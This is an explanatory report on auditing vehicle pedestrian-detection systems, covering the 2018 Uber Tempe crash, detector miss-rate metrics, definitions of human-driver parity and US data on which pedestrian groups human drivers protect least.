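# Auditing vehicle perception systems for the pedestrians whom human drivers already protect least

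## How do vehicles detect pedestrians, and what does "as safe as a human driver" mean?

A vehicle's perception system is the set of sensors and software it uses to detect and track the people and objects around it. Two kinds of product rely on such a system. Pedestrian automatic braking assists a human driver by braking when the car detects a person ahead and the driver does not react in time. An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, with no human driver in charge. The best-known examples are the robotaxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, an attentive driver may still stop a car that has automatic braking, but a robotaxi has no driver to step in.

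Companies and regulators mostly judge these vehicles against human drivers, and the usual target is human parity, which means the system should be at least as safe as a human driver. But human drivers kill some kinds of pedestrians far more often per mile walked than others, and detection software also misses some kinds more often than others. Whether parity is an adequate target therefore depends on how we define detecting a person and driving as safely as a human, and each can be defined in several ways.

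### From sensor to brake

Cameras record colour and fine detail, so software can use their images to read signs and traffic lights. Lidar measures the shape and distance of objects by timing the return of laser pulses. Radar works similarly with radio waves, but it also measures speed and works through rain, fog or dust that would obscure a camera's view. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that safe driving at scale needs all three, though this is disputed and Waymo has a stake in the answer because its cars use all three.

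*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design, in which software then works through four steps. Perception detects and classifies objects and estimates their position and velocity. Prediction forecasts where they will be over the next several seconds. Planning chooses the car's path, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

The log of one crash illustrates these steps and shows that early detection does little good if the later ones fail. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by Uber killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide avenue, away from any crosswalk. A developmental automated driving system was driving the car, and a human operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published a timeline from the system's data.

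The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four and a half seconds it reclassified her as an unknown object, a vehicle, a bicycle, an unknown object again and then a bicycle again. The software predicted an object's path partly from its class (a vehicle in a lane would presumably stay in it) and partly from its tracking history, meaning where it had already been. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded that history. It therefore predicted either that she would stay still or that she would move along the neighbouring lane, and never predicted the path she was walking. The system never classified her as a pedestrian because, the NTSB found, its design made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

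Her predicted path did not coincide with the car's until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, stopping would have required harder braking than the system allowed. Uber had also built in a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. When the pause ended, the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph. The operator had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing cause.

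The car had room to stop. It was 243 feet (74 metres) away 3.9 seconds before impact, and stopping from 45 mph takes about 42 metres even within Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly the system could brake.

The same car, a Volvo, had come from the factory with automatic braking for pedestrians, which switched off whenever Uber's system took over. Volvo later simulated the crash in 20 versions, varying the woman's speed and angle of crossing. The factory braking avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are a best case, but they suggest that a system designed to do more of the driving isn't necessarily safer.

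After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the object was reclassified, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could no longer avoid a collision. Waymo has replaced many specialised modules with a few large models. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), one of these models still turns the combined camera, lidar and radar input into a set of objects for later stages, and a separate layer checks every planned path. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further, using "end-to-end" networks that take in raw sensor data and output steering commands directly. An auditor can count missed pedestrians only if a system outputs the pedestrians it has found. Some end-to-end systems keep such an intermediate output, but where one does not, the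 auditor can assess only how the vehicle drives.

### What counts as a miss

The detector is the model within a perception system that marks people in an image or other sensor reading. It outputs rectangular boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards every box that scores below a chosen threshold. To test a detector, researchers compare its boxes with those that annotators have drawn around each pedestrian in the same images.

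The boxes never match exactly, so the field counts a detection when the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover, exceeds 0.5. If an annotator's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels to the right, they share 3,000 square pixels and cover 5,000. The ratio is 0.6, so the detection counts. If the detector's box is instead 20 pixels to the right, the ratio falls to 2,000/6,000, or 0.33. The pedestrian then counts as missed, and the detector's box counts as a false alarm. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), which introduced a large collection of European street images, justifies the fairly lax threshold of 0.5 by pointing to how much a pedestrian's outline varies.

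The miss rate is then the share of labelled pedestrians that the detector fails to mark:

$$\text{miss rate} = 1 - \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Here TP (true positives) is the number of labelled pedestrians that the detector marked, and FN (false negatives) is the number it missed. The miss-rate gap is one group's miss rate minus another's, in percentage points. If the test images contain 200 children and 1,000 adults, and the detector marks 120 of the children and 800 of the adults, the miss rate is 40% for children and 20% for adults, so the gap is 20 points. The overall miss rate is 280 in 1,200, or about 23%, which is close to the adults' rate because most of the pedestrians are adults.

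Papers call this gap the Equal Opportunity Difference but define its sign differently. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) would report the example as −20, since it compares the shares of people detected. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) would report it as +20, since it subtracts the larger group's miss rate from the smaller group's. Neither paper computes a matching gap for false alarms, since a false detection, such as a box drawn around a lamp post, has no age or sex.

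All of these numbers depend on the threshold, so a miss rate means little without it. At a higher threshold, the software discards more boxes, including both false alarms and real people. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran YOLOv12-S, a small general-purpose detector, on about 195,000 labelled pedestrians. It missed 5.9% of them with no threshold, 19.8% at a threshold of 0.25, 31.3% at 0.5, and 62% at 0.75. Gaps between groups also change with the threshold. For another detector, the gap between people seen from the side and people seen from behind grew from 5.8 to 13.6 percentage points over the same range.

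Setting the threshold near zero would produce too many of what Feifel, Franke and colleagues call ghost detections, boxes that have nothing to do with any person. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025), they trained 44 detectors and looked, for each, for the highest threshold at which it missed as few nearby pedestrians as it could. The detector with the fewest ghosts at that setting still produced 0.48 per image, or about one every two images. A car that braked for each of them would be undriveable and would endanger whoever was behind it. Uber's one-second pause was a crude answer to the same problem at a later stage of processing.

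Feifel and colleagues also object to the choice of pedestrians in the test. Benchmarks usually score detectors on a "reasonable" subset of people who are tall enough in the image and mostly unobscured, which can leave out somebody directly in front of the car. They instead counted pedestrians as nearby if they stood within the distance a car needs to stop from 30 km/h, about 22 metres. Of the clearly visible people in their test set, 348 stood within that distance and 1,269 beyond it, so the usual score depended mostly on distant pedestrians. One type of detector ranked second of four on the usual score but last on nearby pedestrians when only ghosts counted as false alarms. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* excludes people who are sitting or lying down from its scoring, so a detector could miss all of them without lowering its score.

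Even a well-chosen miss rate describes single images, whereas a moving car takes many images of the same person. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that detection scores may be only weakly related to how well a car plans its path. In Tempe, for example, the sensors detected the woman seconds before the car hit her.

### Three meanings of human parity

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) concedes that the popular phrase "at least as safe as a human driver" is very hard to define or measure. People use it for at least three different comparisons.

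The most common test of "as safe as a human driver" compares a fleet's crash rate with the average for human drivers. In a typical result, *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had between 82% and 92% fewer crashes, depending on the kind of crash, than an average human driver would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The result covers more than 170 million miles driven to the end of 2025. This test is useful because it counts real harm, but the human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, and a single figure for all crashes doesn't show who was hit.

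In a reference-driver comparison, engineers specify a model of a competent driver, with a stated reaction time and braking force, and ask whether the system does at least as well in each scenario. The UN's Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, contains such a model, according to the *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023). The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If a person steps out 30 metres ahead of a car doing 30 mph, a model driver who brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a one-second reaction time stops in about 26 metres. With a reaction time of one and a half seconds, the driver needs 33 metres and hits the person, so a system that also hits the person matches the benchmark.

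Parity can also mean a legal standard of careful driving. The standard in British law is a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers" (Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles*, 2024). The British government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) stresses that this is stricter than the average across all drivers, which includes impaired and distracted ones. It proposes to test for the standard through behaviours such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the road, with no numerical crash target. The reference driver can also serve as a test of the legal standard, but it doesn't have to. In a May 2026 proposal for UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the United Kingdom treated reference drivers and behaviours as alternative ways of applying the same words.

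The three standards can lead to different conclusions about the same system. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator in Tempe would probably have had time to avoid the woman or soften the impact, so Uber's system did worse than a competent driver in that scenario. One death is very little evidence about the fleet's crash rate. Such a system could also pass every scenario in a test catalogue if none included a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road.

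### Exposure, and who belongs to a group

A crash count measures risk only when divided by exposure, the amount of walking or driving over which the crashes occurred. On the stretch of avenue where the woman died, records from the previous ten years showed no pedestrians killed or injured, perhaps because very few people walked there. About 16,800 vehicles a day drove north along the avenue, while a 24-hour count found 66 pedestrians, which the NTSB thought was higher than usual because of a musical event nearby.

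For a vehicle fleet, the natural measure of exposure is miles driven, and human and automated driving have to be compared in the same setting. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns against using a generic national fatality rate as the human benchmark for cars that drive only on particular roads and in particular conditions. It adds that a credible target should consider whether pedestrians and other vulnerable road users face greater risk.

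However, death rates per mile driven don't show how risk differs between groups of pedestrians. If, in one year, ten older people and ten younger adults are killed while walking in a city, the two groups have the same death rate per mile driven, because the cars' mileage is the same for both. But if the older people walked 20 million miles in total and the younger adults walked 100 million, each mile on foot was five times as dangerous for the older group. Comparing groups requires an estimate of how much each group walks, ideally on the streets and at the hours in question, and these estimates are much harder to get than a fleet's mileage.

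A "group" here can be defined by personal traits, such as the age, gender and skin tone labels that Li and colleagues used, or by circumstances, such as walking on an unlit road. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used circumstantial categories, including the direction a person faces and which joints an obstacle hides. The woman in Tempe was on foot at night, outside a crosswalk and pushing a bicycle, so she belonged to several circumstantial groups at once. The system's design had left out at least one of them, and an audit by age, gender and skin tone alone would not have found the omission.

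The effects of traits and circumstances also overlap. Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children more often than adults partly because children take up less of the image. An adult who is further away also takes up less of the image, so part of the apparent age gap may be due to size. To separate the two effects, an auditor has to compare children with adults of the same height in pixels.

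## Which pedestrians do human drivers protect least, and is it because they do not see them?

Between 2010 and 2020, 60,078 pedestrians died in crashes on US public roads, according to the National Academies' *Improving Pedestrian Safety at Night* (2025). Each has an entry in the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), a federal census of road deaths that draws on police reports. Most of what researchers know about who these people were comes from FARS.

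FARS data make it fairly easy to find which groups of pedestrians die more often than others, but it is much harder to explain why. The explanation matters for automated vehicles. If drivers kill some people more often because they can't see them, better sensors might close the gap. If the cause is fast roads with nowhere safe to cross, better sensors could save lives in every group and still leave the ratio between groups roughly unchanged.

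### Deaths by race, per mile and per person

The best estimate by race comes from Raifman and Choma (2022), in *Disparities in Activity and Traffic Fatalities by Race/Ethnicity*. They divided the average yearly deaths in FARS for 2016 to 2018 by miles walked, which they estimated from a 2017 national travel survey. About 130,000 households each reported all their members' travel on one assigned day for that survey.

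Black Americans died at a rate of 40.92 per 100 million miles walked (95% confidence interval 36.6 to 46.4) and White Americans at 18.77 (17.3 to 20.5), so a mile on foot was 2.2 times as deadly for Black Americans. The two intervals don't come close to overlapping. Hispanic Americans fell in between, and Asian Americans had a lower rate than White Americans. In metropolitan areas of more than a million people, the rates were 35.2 for Black, 27.9 for Hispanic and 16.5 for White pedestrians, so living in cities doesn't explain the gap.

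Many older comparisons divide deaths by population instead. Multiplying the rate per mile by the miles each person walks in a year converts one measure into the other:

$$\text{deaths per person} = \text{deaths per mile} \times \text{miles per person}$$

Black Americans walked an estimated 72 miles per person per year, and White Americans walked 82. At those distances, the death rates are about 2.9 per 100,000 Black Americans and 1.5 per 100,000 White Americans, a ratio of 1.9. This per-person ratio understates the disparity per mile because Black Americans walk less. The choice of measure matters far more for cycling. Raifman and Choma found a ratio of 4.5 per mile, while an earlier analysis found a ratio of 1.25 per person.

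The rate per mile is the better guide to how dangerous a given walk is. Unlike the rate per person, it doesn't fall just because people find their streets so dangerous that they stop walking. But it counts a mile beside a six-lane road the same as a mile through a quiet estate.

In darkness, the ratio of the Black pedestrian rate to the White rate rises to 3.4. The National Safety Council's *Disparities by Race or Ethnic Origin*, which draws on the same study, puts the Hispanic rate in darkness at 84% above the White rate.

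The per-mile ratio of 3.4 deserves some caution because it depends on rough estimates of how far people walk in the dark. Black Americans are estimated to walk 7.5 miles per person per year in darkness (interval 5.3 to 9.6), and White Americans 12 (8.9 to 15). If the true figure for Black Americans were 9.6 miles, the ratio would fall to about 2.6. If the figure for White Americans were also only 8.9, the ratio would be about 2. The per-person ratio in darkness is about 2.1, only slightly higher than the 1.9 for all hours.

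The National Academies also suggest that Black Americans may do more of their walking in the dark, because a larger share of Black workers than White workers work at night and Black Americans own fewer cars. If so, the survey has undercounted the miles they walk, and the 3.4 figure is too high.

The evidence that darkness makes the disparity worse is stronger, because it comes from death records and doesn't depend on estimates of mileage. About 80% of Black pedestrian deaths happened in darkness, compared with 72% of White pedestrian deaths. The odds that a death happened in darkness were still 32% higher for Black pedestrians after the National Academies' researchers controlled for road type, speed limit, alcohol, age and many other factors. *An exploration of pedestrian fatalities by race in the United States* (Sanders and Schneider, 2022) found the same pattern for Black and Native American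 pedestrians in deaths from 2012 to 2017.

### Children and older people

The available death rates by age are per person. *Disparities in road crash mortality among pedestrians using wheelchairs in the USA* (Kraemer and Benton, 2015) reports that, in the general population, 2.42 pedestrians die a year per 100,000 people aged 65 and over, compared with 1.63 for those aged 30 to 49 and 1.52 for all ages. Older people probably walk fewer miles than younger adults, in which case their disadvantage is larger per mile than per person. The paper also reports a rate of 2.15 for men and 0.91 for women, a wider gap than the one between the age groups.

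Children, by contrast, make up relatively few of the pedestrians killed by human drivers. People under 15 made up only 4% of the pedestrians who died between 2010 and 2020, while those aged 65 and over made up 20%. The National Academies also compared deaths in 2015–2019 with those in 2010–2014 and found that the odds of a victim being under 16 had fallen by about a quarter, while the odds of a victim being over 64 had risen slightly. We can't tell from the death records how much of children's low share is due to drivers taking care and how much to parents keeping children away from roads.

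Sanders and Schneider also found that Black and Hispanic victims were more likely than White victims to be under 16, and Asian victims more likely to be 65 or over. These comparisons include only people who died, so they don't measure any particular child's risk. Part of the pattern may be due to Black and Hispanic Americans being younger on average, as Hamann, Peek-Asa and Butcher (2020) point out about their own hospital figures in *Racial disparities in pedestrian-related injury hospitalizations in the United States*.

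### Wheelchair users

Counting wheelchair users who die in crashes is difficult because police often fail to record the wheelchair. Kraemer and Benton got round this with capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals. They compiled two incomplete lists of deaths from 2006 to 2012: 185 that FARS coded as involving a wheelchair, and 107 from newspaper reports. Only 37 deaths appeared on both. FARS had therefore caught about 35% of the newspaper cases, and if it caught the same share of all cases, the true total must be nearly three times 185. With a standard correction for small samples:

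$$N = \frac{(107+1)(185+1)}{37+1} - 1 \approx 528$$

The method assumes that a death on one list is no more likely than any other death to appear on the other list. That may not quite hold, because news stories can also originate with the police, so the method probably undercounts deaths.

The 528 deaths amount to 2.07 per 100,000 wheelchair users per year, 36% above the rate for the whole population. The interval runs from 1.60 to 2.54, so the excess could be small.

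The 36% figure also compares populations of very different ages. The study's numbers imply that people aged 65 and over accounted for more than half of the wheelchair users' person-years, and older people die more often as pedestrians whether or not they use a wheelchair. If wheelchair users had died at the general population's rates for their ages, between 510 and 540 would have died, which is about the number Kraemer and Benton estimated.

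So age may explain most of the overall excess, but not most of the excess among men. The same calculation for men aged 30 and over gives about 290 expected deaths, while the estimates for those men add up to 416, or 44% more. The excess is clearest among men aged 50 to 64 who used wheelchairs, whose death rate was 75% above that of other men their age. Women who used wheelchairs died at a slightly lower rate than women in general, though the difference could be due to chance.

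These rates are all per person. No study in this literature has measured how far wheelchair users travel along and across roads. If they travel much less than other people, their risk per mile could be far more than 36% above average.

Kraemer and Benton suspected that drivers fail to notice wheelchair users. They found no sign that the driver had braked or steered away in 76.4% of the crashes for which this was on record, and police attributed 15% of crashes partly to the wheelchair user not being visible. Both figures are limited evidence, because a driver may also fail to react while looking at a phone or after seeing the person too late, and there is no matching figure for pedestrians on foot. Medical Xpress' *Majority of car-pedestrian deaths happen to those in wheelchairs, often at intersections* (2015) quotes Kraemer as saying that the study was not designed to find the cause. He suggests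 that wheelchair users' speed, location and height might make them less conspicuous, and calls for more research. The article's headline is wrong, as the real share is under 2%.

Nearly half of these crashes happened at intersections, compared with 18% of all pedestrian deaths in the National Academies' figures. Of the wheelchair users who died at intersections, almost half were in a crosswalk, and 39% were at intersections with no signal or sign to stop traffic. Police recorded a driver's failure to yield in 21% of all these crashes.

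### Darkness and fast roads

About 22% of walking trips start between 6 pm and 6 am, but 74% of pedestrian deaths happen in darkness. These figures suggest that a walk at night is about ten times as likely to end in death as a walk by day, though the estimate is rough because it is still light at 6 pm in summer. Deaths in darkness rose by 63% between 2010 and 2020, while all other deaths rose by 21%.

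Groups differ a good deal in how much of their risk comes after dark. The table combines the National Academies' figures for 2010–2020 with Kraemer and Benton's for wheelchair users in 2006–2012.

| Group | Share of deaths that happened in darkness |
|---|---|
| Native American pedestrians | 86% |
| Black pedestrians | 80% |
| Hispanic pedestrians | 75% |
| All pedestrians | 74% |
| White pedestrians | 72% |
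| Aged 65 and over | 55% |
| Wheelchair users | 48% |
| Under 15 | 37% |

Poor visibility at night can't be the main reason child pedestrians die, since most of them die in daylight or twilight. It also accounts for less of the risk to older people and wheelchair users than to other pedestrians. The age pattern presumably reflects who is out at night.

On roads with speed limits of 30 mph or below, 55% of pedestrian deaths happened in darkness, compared with 81% on roads with limits of 55 mph or more. When the vehicle was turning, and so moving slowly, fewer than 30% of the deaths happened in darkness, compared with 79% when it was going straight. The National Academies' researchers infer that, above a certain speed, drivers at night don't see a person soon enough to stop. That fits the physics described in the next part, though another possible explanation is that drivers use big roads more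 at night than by day.

Most of these roads are arterials, the wide through-roads that carry traffic across a city. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Pedestrian Fatalities on Urban Arterial Roads at Night* (2025) attributes almost all of the national rise in pedestrian deaths since 2009 to deaths in darkness, and most of it to urban arterials. Its researchers visited the scene of one death in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The victim was crossing at a junction with no marked crosswalk, where many others also crossed. To reach the nearest marked crosswalk, a pedestrian had to walk several hundred feet along a poorly lit road without a continuous pavement. In the three other cities they studied (Albuquerque, Charlotte and Memphis), crashes were concentrated in poorer neighbourhoods, increasingly so in recent years.

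Road design probably explains some of the racial gap. Sanders and Schneider found links between road design and where different groups live, and concluded that the same dangerous features affect everyone but affect some races more than others. Raifman and Choma couldn't test this because the travel survey is too small to show which streets people walked on.

*The Impact of Streetlight Placement on Trends and Disparities in Pedestrian-Motor Vehicle Crashes* (Peitzman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) maps Boston's streetlights against 4,529 crashes between 2016 and 2023 in which a vehicle hit a pedestrian and an ambulance attended. Among neighbourhoods with similar crash histories, those with more residents of colour had fewer lights, with about 39 per kilometre where 80% of residents were people of colour, compared with about 47 where 29% were. Without accounting for crash history, neighbourhoods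 with more residents of colour had just as many lights as others, because they had more crashes and the city tends to put lights where crashes have been frequent.

Crashes and the racial disparity also fell faster where there were more lights. Each extra light was associated with a fall in crashes nearly three times as large by day as by night. Better visibility can hardly explain that, even though streetlights also come on in fog and heavy rain. Peitzman and colleagues acknowledge that lights may be a marker for other spending on the street, such as crosswalks and signals. Although the study is good evidence that neighbourhoods get different roads, it is rather poor evidence that lighting itself caused these falls. It also classifies neighbourhoods rather than the people whom drivers hit.

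### Being hit, and dying of it

A group can have a high death rate because drivers hit its members more often, because the impacts are harder, or because the victims are less likely to survive. Hospital records help to separate these causes. They also include injuries that the police never hear about. *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads* estimates that police-based data miss about 16% of non-fatal pedestrian injuries.

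Hamann and colleagues used a national sample of hospital records covering an estimated 376,000 pedestrian admissions between 2009 and 2016. Hospitals admitted 15.6 pedestrians a year per 100,000 Black people and 13.0 per 100,000 White people, a ratio of 1.2. The ratio for deaths per person is 1.9, although the years differ somewhat. This larger gap suggests that the crashes themselves are worse for Black pedestrians, because if they were more frequent but otherwise similar, the two ratios should be about the same. Black patients also had more serious injuries. 34.5% had major or extreme loss of function, compared with 30.2% of White patients, and a larger share stayed in hospital for over a week. Higher vehicle speeds would produce both the more serious injuries and the larger gap in deaths.

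Hospital care seems to explain little of the difference in deaths. 2.8% of Black patients died in hospital, compared with 2.6% of White patients. If Black patients had died at the same rate as White patients, there would have been about 115 fewer deaths over eight years, while roughly 1,000 Black pedestrians were dying each year. But Black patients were much younger, so at any given age their chances may have been worse than the overall figures show. Hospital records also leave out people who died before admission, perhaps while waiting for an ambulance.

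Frailty probably does matter for older people. People under 15 accounted for about 12% of the admissions but only 4% of pedestrian deaths, while people aged 65 and over accounted for 17% of the admissions and 20% of deaths. Deaths were more than three times as common among older people as among children, relative to admissions. Some of this difference could come from the kinds of road each group crosses, or from hospitals admitting children more readily with minor injuries. But if frailty explains much of it, older people would face a higher death rate even if drivers saw them and yielded to them just as they do everyone else.

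### What drivers can see at night

Drivers see pedestrians poorly in the dark. The IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, explains that low light reduces a driver's sensitivity to contrast, which makes it harder to pick out a dark shape against a dark road.

Visual Expert, a consultant's website, describes an experiment in which the average driver was 150 feet (46 metres) away when they noticed a dark-clothed person standing just to the right of the car's path. Nine in ten drivers noticed the person at between 50 and 250 feet. The distances halved when the person stood on the left.

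The slower of the two model drivers described earlier, who needs 33 metres to stop from 30 mph, would need about 50 metres from 40 mph and 80 metres from 55 mph. At 30 mph, the average driver in the experiment would stop for the person on the right with some room to spare, but at 40 mph would hit them. The driver would notice someone on the left at 23 metres, too late to stop even from 30 mph.

US deaths partly fit this. Among pedestrians who died at intersections, 78% of those crossing from the driver's left died in darkness, compared with 70% of those crossing from the right. The difference was not statistically significant once the National Academies' researchers controlled for other factors. Drivers don't slow down to compensate either, and on roads built for speed they often exceed the limit, particularly at night, according to a companion guide from the National Academies.

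Clothing greatly affects whether drivers recognise pedestrians at night. Wood, Tyrrell and Carberry (2005), in *Limitations in Drivers' Ability to Recognize Pedestrians at Night*, asked ten younger and ten older people to drive a closed circuit and respond as soon as they recognised a pedestrian. Drivers using dipped headlights and facing glare recognised 5% of the pedestrians who wore black. Drivers facing no glare recognised all of the pedestrians who wore reflective strips placed to show the movement of the limbs. Older drivers did worse than younger ones.

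The strips work partly because they help drivers recognise a person and not just see a light. *Comparing a Timed Exposure Methodology to the Nighttime Recognition Responses from SHRP* distinguishes seeing something from recognising it. For example, a driver who sees a poorly designed safety vest may make out only a floating light. In that research, two-thirds of the people who failed to respond to a ball said they had seen it.

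Pedestrians typically overestimate how recognisable they are to oncoming drivers, as Rosenberg (2010) notes in *The Effects of Headlight Intensity and Clothing Contrast*. Someone who can see a car's headlights from half a mile away may well assume that the driver can see them too.

Height is the obvious factor to test next, since it could matter for both children and wheelchair users. Drivers might miss them because they are hidden behind a parked car or are below where drivers usually look. The support for this idea comes from hypotheses like Kraemer's and from a case study and literature review of wheelchairs at night, which Kraemer and Benton cite. None of the experiments described here varied the pedestrian's height alone.

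### Is dark skin harder for drivers to see?

Black pedestrians die disproportionately at night, but that alone doesn't show that drivers fail to see them. Only one of these experiments tested skin tone directly. The National Academies' researchers had people in a driving simulator approach night-time crossings where a pedestrian with either light or very dark skin (types II and VI on a six-step scale) stepped out. They also varied the lighting, speed limit and road markings. They analysed data from 42 drivers and expected the light-skinned pedestrians to be more visible.

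Drivers looked at the dark-skinned pedestrians about a quarter of a second longer. The researchers suggest that drivers had to search harder because these pedestrians were more difficult to identify. That's possible, but a longer look could equally mean that drivers had spotted the person earlier. The distance at which a driver first recognises somebody would be a much better measure of visibility than how long the driver looks.

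The speed results are inconclusive. Drivers approached dark-skinned pedestrians 0.4 mph faster than light-skinned ones where the limit was 25 mph, but 1.5 mph slower where it was 40 mph. There were ten crashes or near-crashes, five with each group, which is far too few to detect a moderate difference. Nine of the ten happened where the limit was 40 mph.

When asked after the experiment what had differed between the pedestrians, 84% of the drivers mentioned skin and clothing. If clothing did differ along with skin tone, the experiment can't separate their effects, and clothing is already known to matter a great deal. The sample also included no Black drivers, and most of the drivers were under 35.

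No study found for this report isolates skin tone as a cause of drivers failing to see pedestrians, though it could be one. Any effect at night is probably much smaller than that of a black coat, because clothing covers most of a pedestrian's body, and a face and two hands are small targets at 50 metres. An experiment could settle the matter by dressing light- and dark-skinned pedestrians identically and measuring how far away drivers recognise them under real headlights. The National Academies list the relationship between lighting and skin tone among the questions that need more research.

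### Drivers who do not yield

A driver can also see a pedestrian and not stop. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, tested whether race affects this. They trained three Black men and three White men to approach a marked crosswalk in the same way, at a site with no traffic signal in central Portland, Oregon. Observers counted the cars that passed before one stopped. Over 88 trials and 173 drivers, twice as many cars passed the Black men as passed the White men, and the Black men waited 32% longer.

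The effect is large, but it comes from one crosswalk and only six men, and differences in their build, bearing or expression could also have influenced drivers. The observers could see which man was waiting, which could have biased what they recorded. The experiment measured delay, not danger, although a pedestrian who has been passed by several cars may take a risk to get across. Some of the drivers who didn't stop may not have noticed the man at all, so even here it is hard to separate a failure to see from a refusal to yield completely.

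The team's follow-up, *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (2017), addressed some of these limits by examining the pedestrian's gender and more characteristics of the drivers and the crosswalks.

For *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes*, Coughenour and colleagues (2017) sent one Black woman and one White woman across mid-block crosswalks in a richer and a poorer neighbourhood of Las Vegas. In the richer neighbourhood, more cars drove through the crosswalk while the Black woman was already in the road than while the White woman was. This is closer to a real hazard than a longer wait at the kerb. But drivers in the richer neighbourhood were also less likely than those in the poorer one to stop for the White woman at the kerb, so the results are mixed. And with only one woman of each race, the study can't separate the effect of race from that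 of other differences between the two women.

The experiments make it plausible that drivers treat Black pedestrians worse at crosswalks, and a driving model trained on human examples could reproduce this behavior. But the behavior can't account for much of the gap in deaths, because only about one pedestrian death in ten happens in a marked crosswalk, and fewer than one in five at an intersection.

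### Which groups have a visibility problem?

The evidence that drivers fail to see pedestrians is solid only for groups defined by circumstance, which are people in dark clothes, people on unlit roads, and people in front of fast cars at night. The evidence for wheelchair users is suggestive, and about half of their deaths happen in daylight. There is little evidence that drivers overlook children or older people, and frailty explains older people's higher death rate at least as well.

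Black pedestrians have the best-documented excess risk per mile of any group here, but there is no good evidence that drivers find them harder to see. Drivers see all pedestrians poorly at night. This can still harm Black pedestrians more than White pedestrians if Black neighbourhoods have faster roads and fewer lights relative to the danger, and if more Black pedestrian deaths happen after dark.

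## Can a system match the human average and still endanger some groups?

It can, because the average depends mostly on whoever does most of the walking. To get the average risk to pedestrians, we multiply each group's risk by its share of the exposure and add up the results:

$$R = \sum_g w_g r_g$$

Here $r_g$ is the risk to group $g$ per mile walked, and $w_g$ is that group's share of all the miles walked.

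In an invented city, pedestrians in group X do 90% of the walking and those in group Y do 10%. Human drivers kill 10 people in group X and 30 in group Y per 100 million miles each group walks. That threefold difference lies between Raifman and Choma's all-hours and night-time ratios for Black and White Americans. The average is 12 deaths per 100 million miles (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30).

Now suppose that an automated driving system takes over all the driving in the city and that people walk as much as before. The table shows four possible systems.

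| Who drives | Risk to group X | Risk to group Y | Average risk | Y's risk divided by X's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 10 | 30 | 12 | 3 |
| System 1 | 5 | 60 | 10.5 | 12 |
| System 2 | 10 | 30 | 12 | 3 |
| System 3 | 2 | 24 | 4.2 | 12 |
| System 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 |

### What the average leaves out

All four systems are at least as safe as human drivers on average, including System 1, which doubles the risk to group Y. For every 100 million miles walked in the city as a whole, System 1 prevents 4.5 deaths in group X and adds 3 in group Y. Someone who looked only at the average would see 1.5 fewer deaths and not learn that group Y was worse off.

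A stricter test, known as group non-inferiority, requires a system to be at least as safe as human drivers for each group. System 1 fails this test and System 2 passes it, but under System 2 a mile on foot is still three times as deadly for group Y. A system can therefore pass while reproducing whatever part of that gap comes from how people drive.

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), an expert group advising the European Commission says that, at a minimum, these vehicles must not put any category of road user at more risk than conventional driving does. This requirement applies to every new model and update, so a company can't offset a bad release against its good ones. The group also recommends reducing large disparities in harm relative to exposure, for example by having cars give cyclists more room, provided that nobody else's risk rises above its current level. It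 adds that such measures make sense only if the car can reliably detect the people it is supposed to protect.

A system that has reached a fixed human baseline also needs no further improvement to pass. Even if engineers could build System 3, a company could still pass by selling System 2, with which 7.8 more people would die per 100 million miles walked.

Comparing a car with a low baseline can even hide the fact that automation makes it more dangerous. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine an automated car that is 10% safer than the average car on the road only because it has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The same car would be safer with a person driving. They cite an analysis in which early adopters of one automation feature crashed an estimated 11% more often with the feature on than off,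 though still much less often than the average US vehicle.

System 3 makes both groups safer, cutting group X's risk by 80% and group Y's by 20%, yet the ratio of Y's risk to X's rises from 3 to 12, and group Y's share of the deaths rises from 25% to 57%. System 1 produces the same ratio and share, so an auditor who knew only those figures couldn't tell a system that doubles group Y's risk from one that cuts it by a fifth. To find out whether a group is worse off, the auditor has to compare the group's risk under the system with its risk from human drivers.

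System 3 kills about half as many people in total as System 4, but group Y is three times as safe under System 4. Which system is better depends on a value judgment about how much extra weight, if any, to give the people at highest risk.

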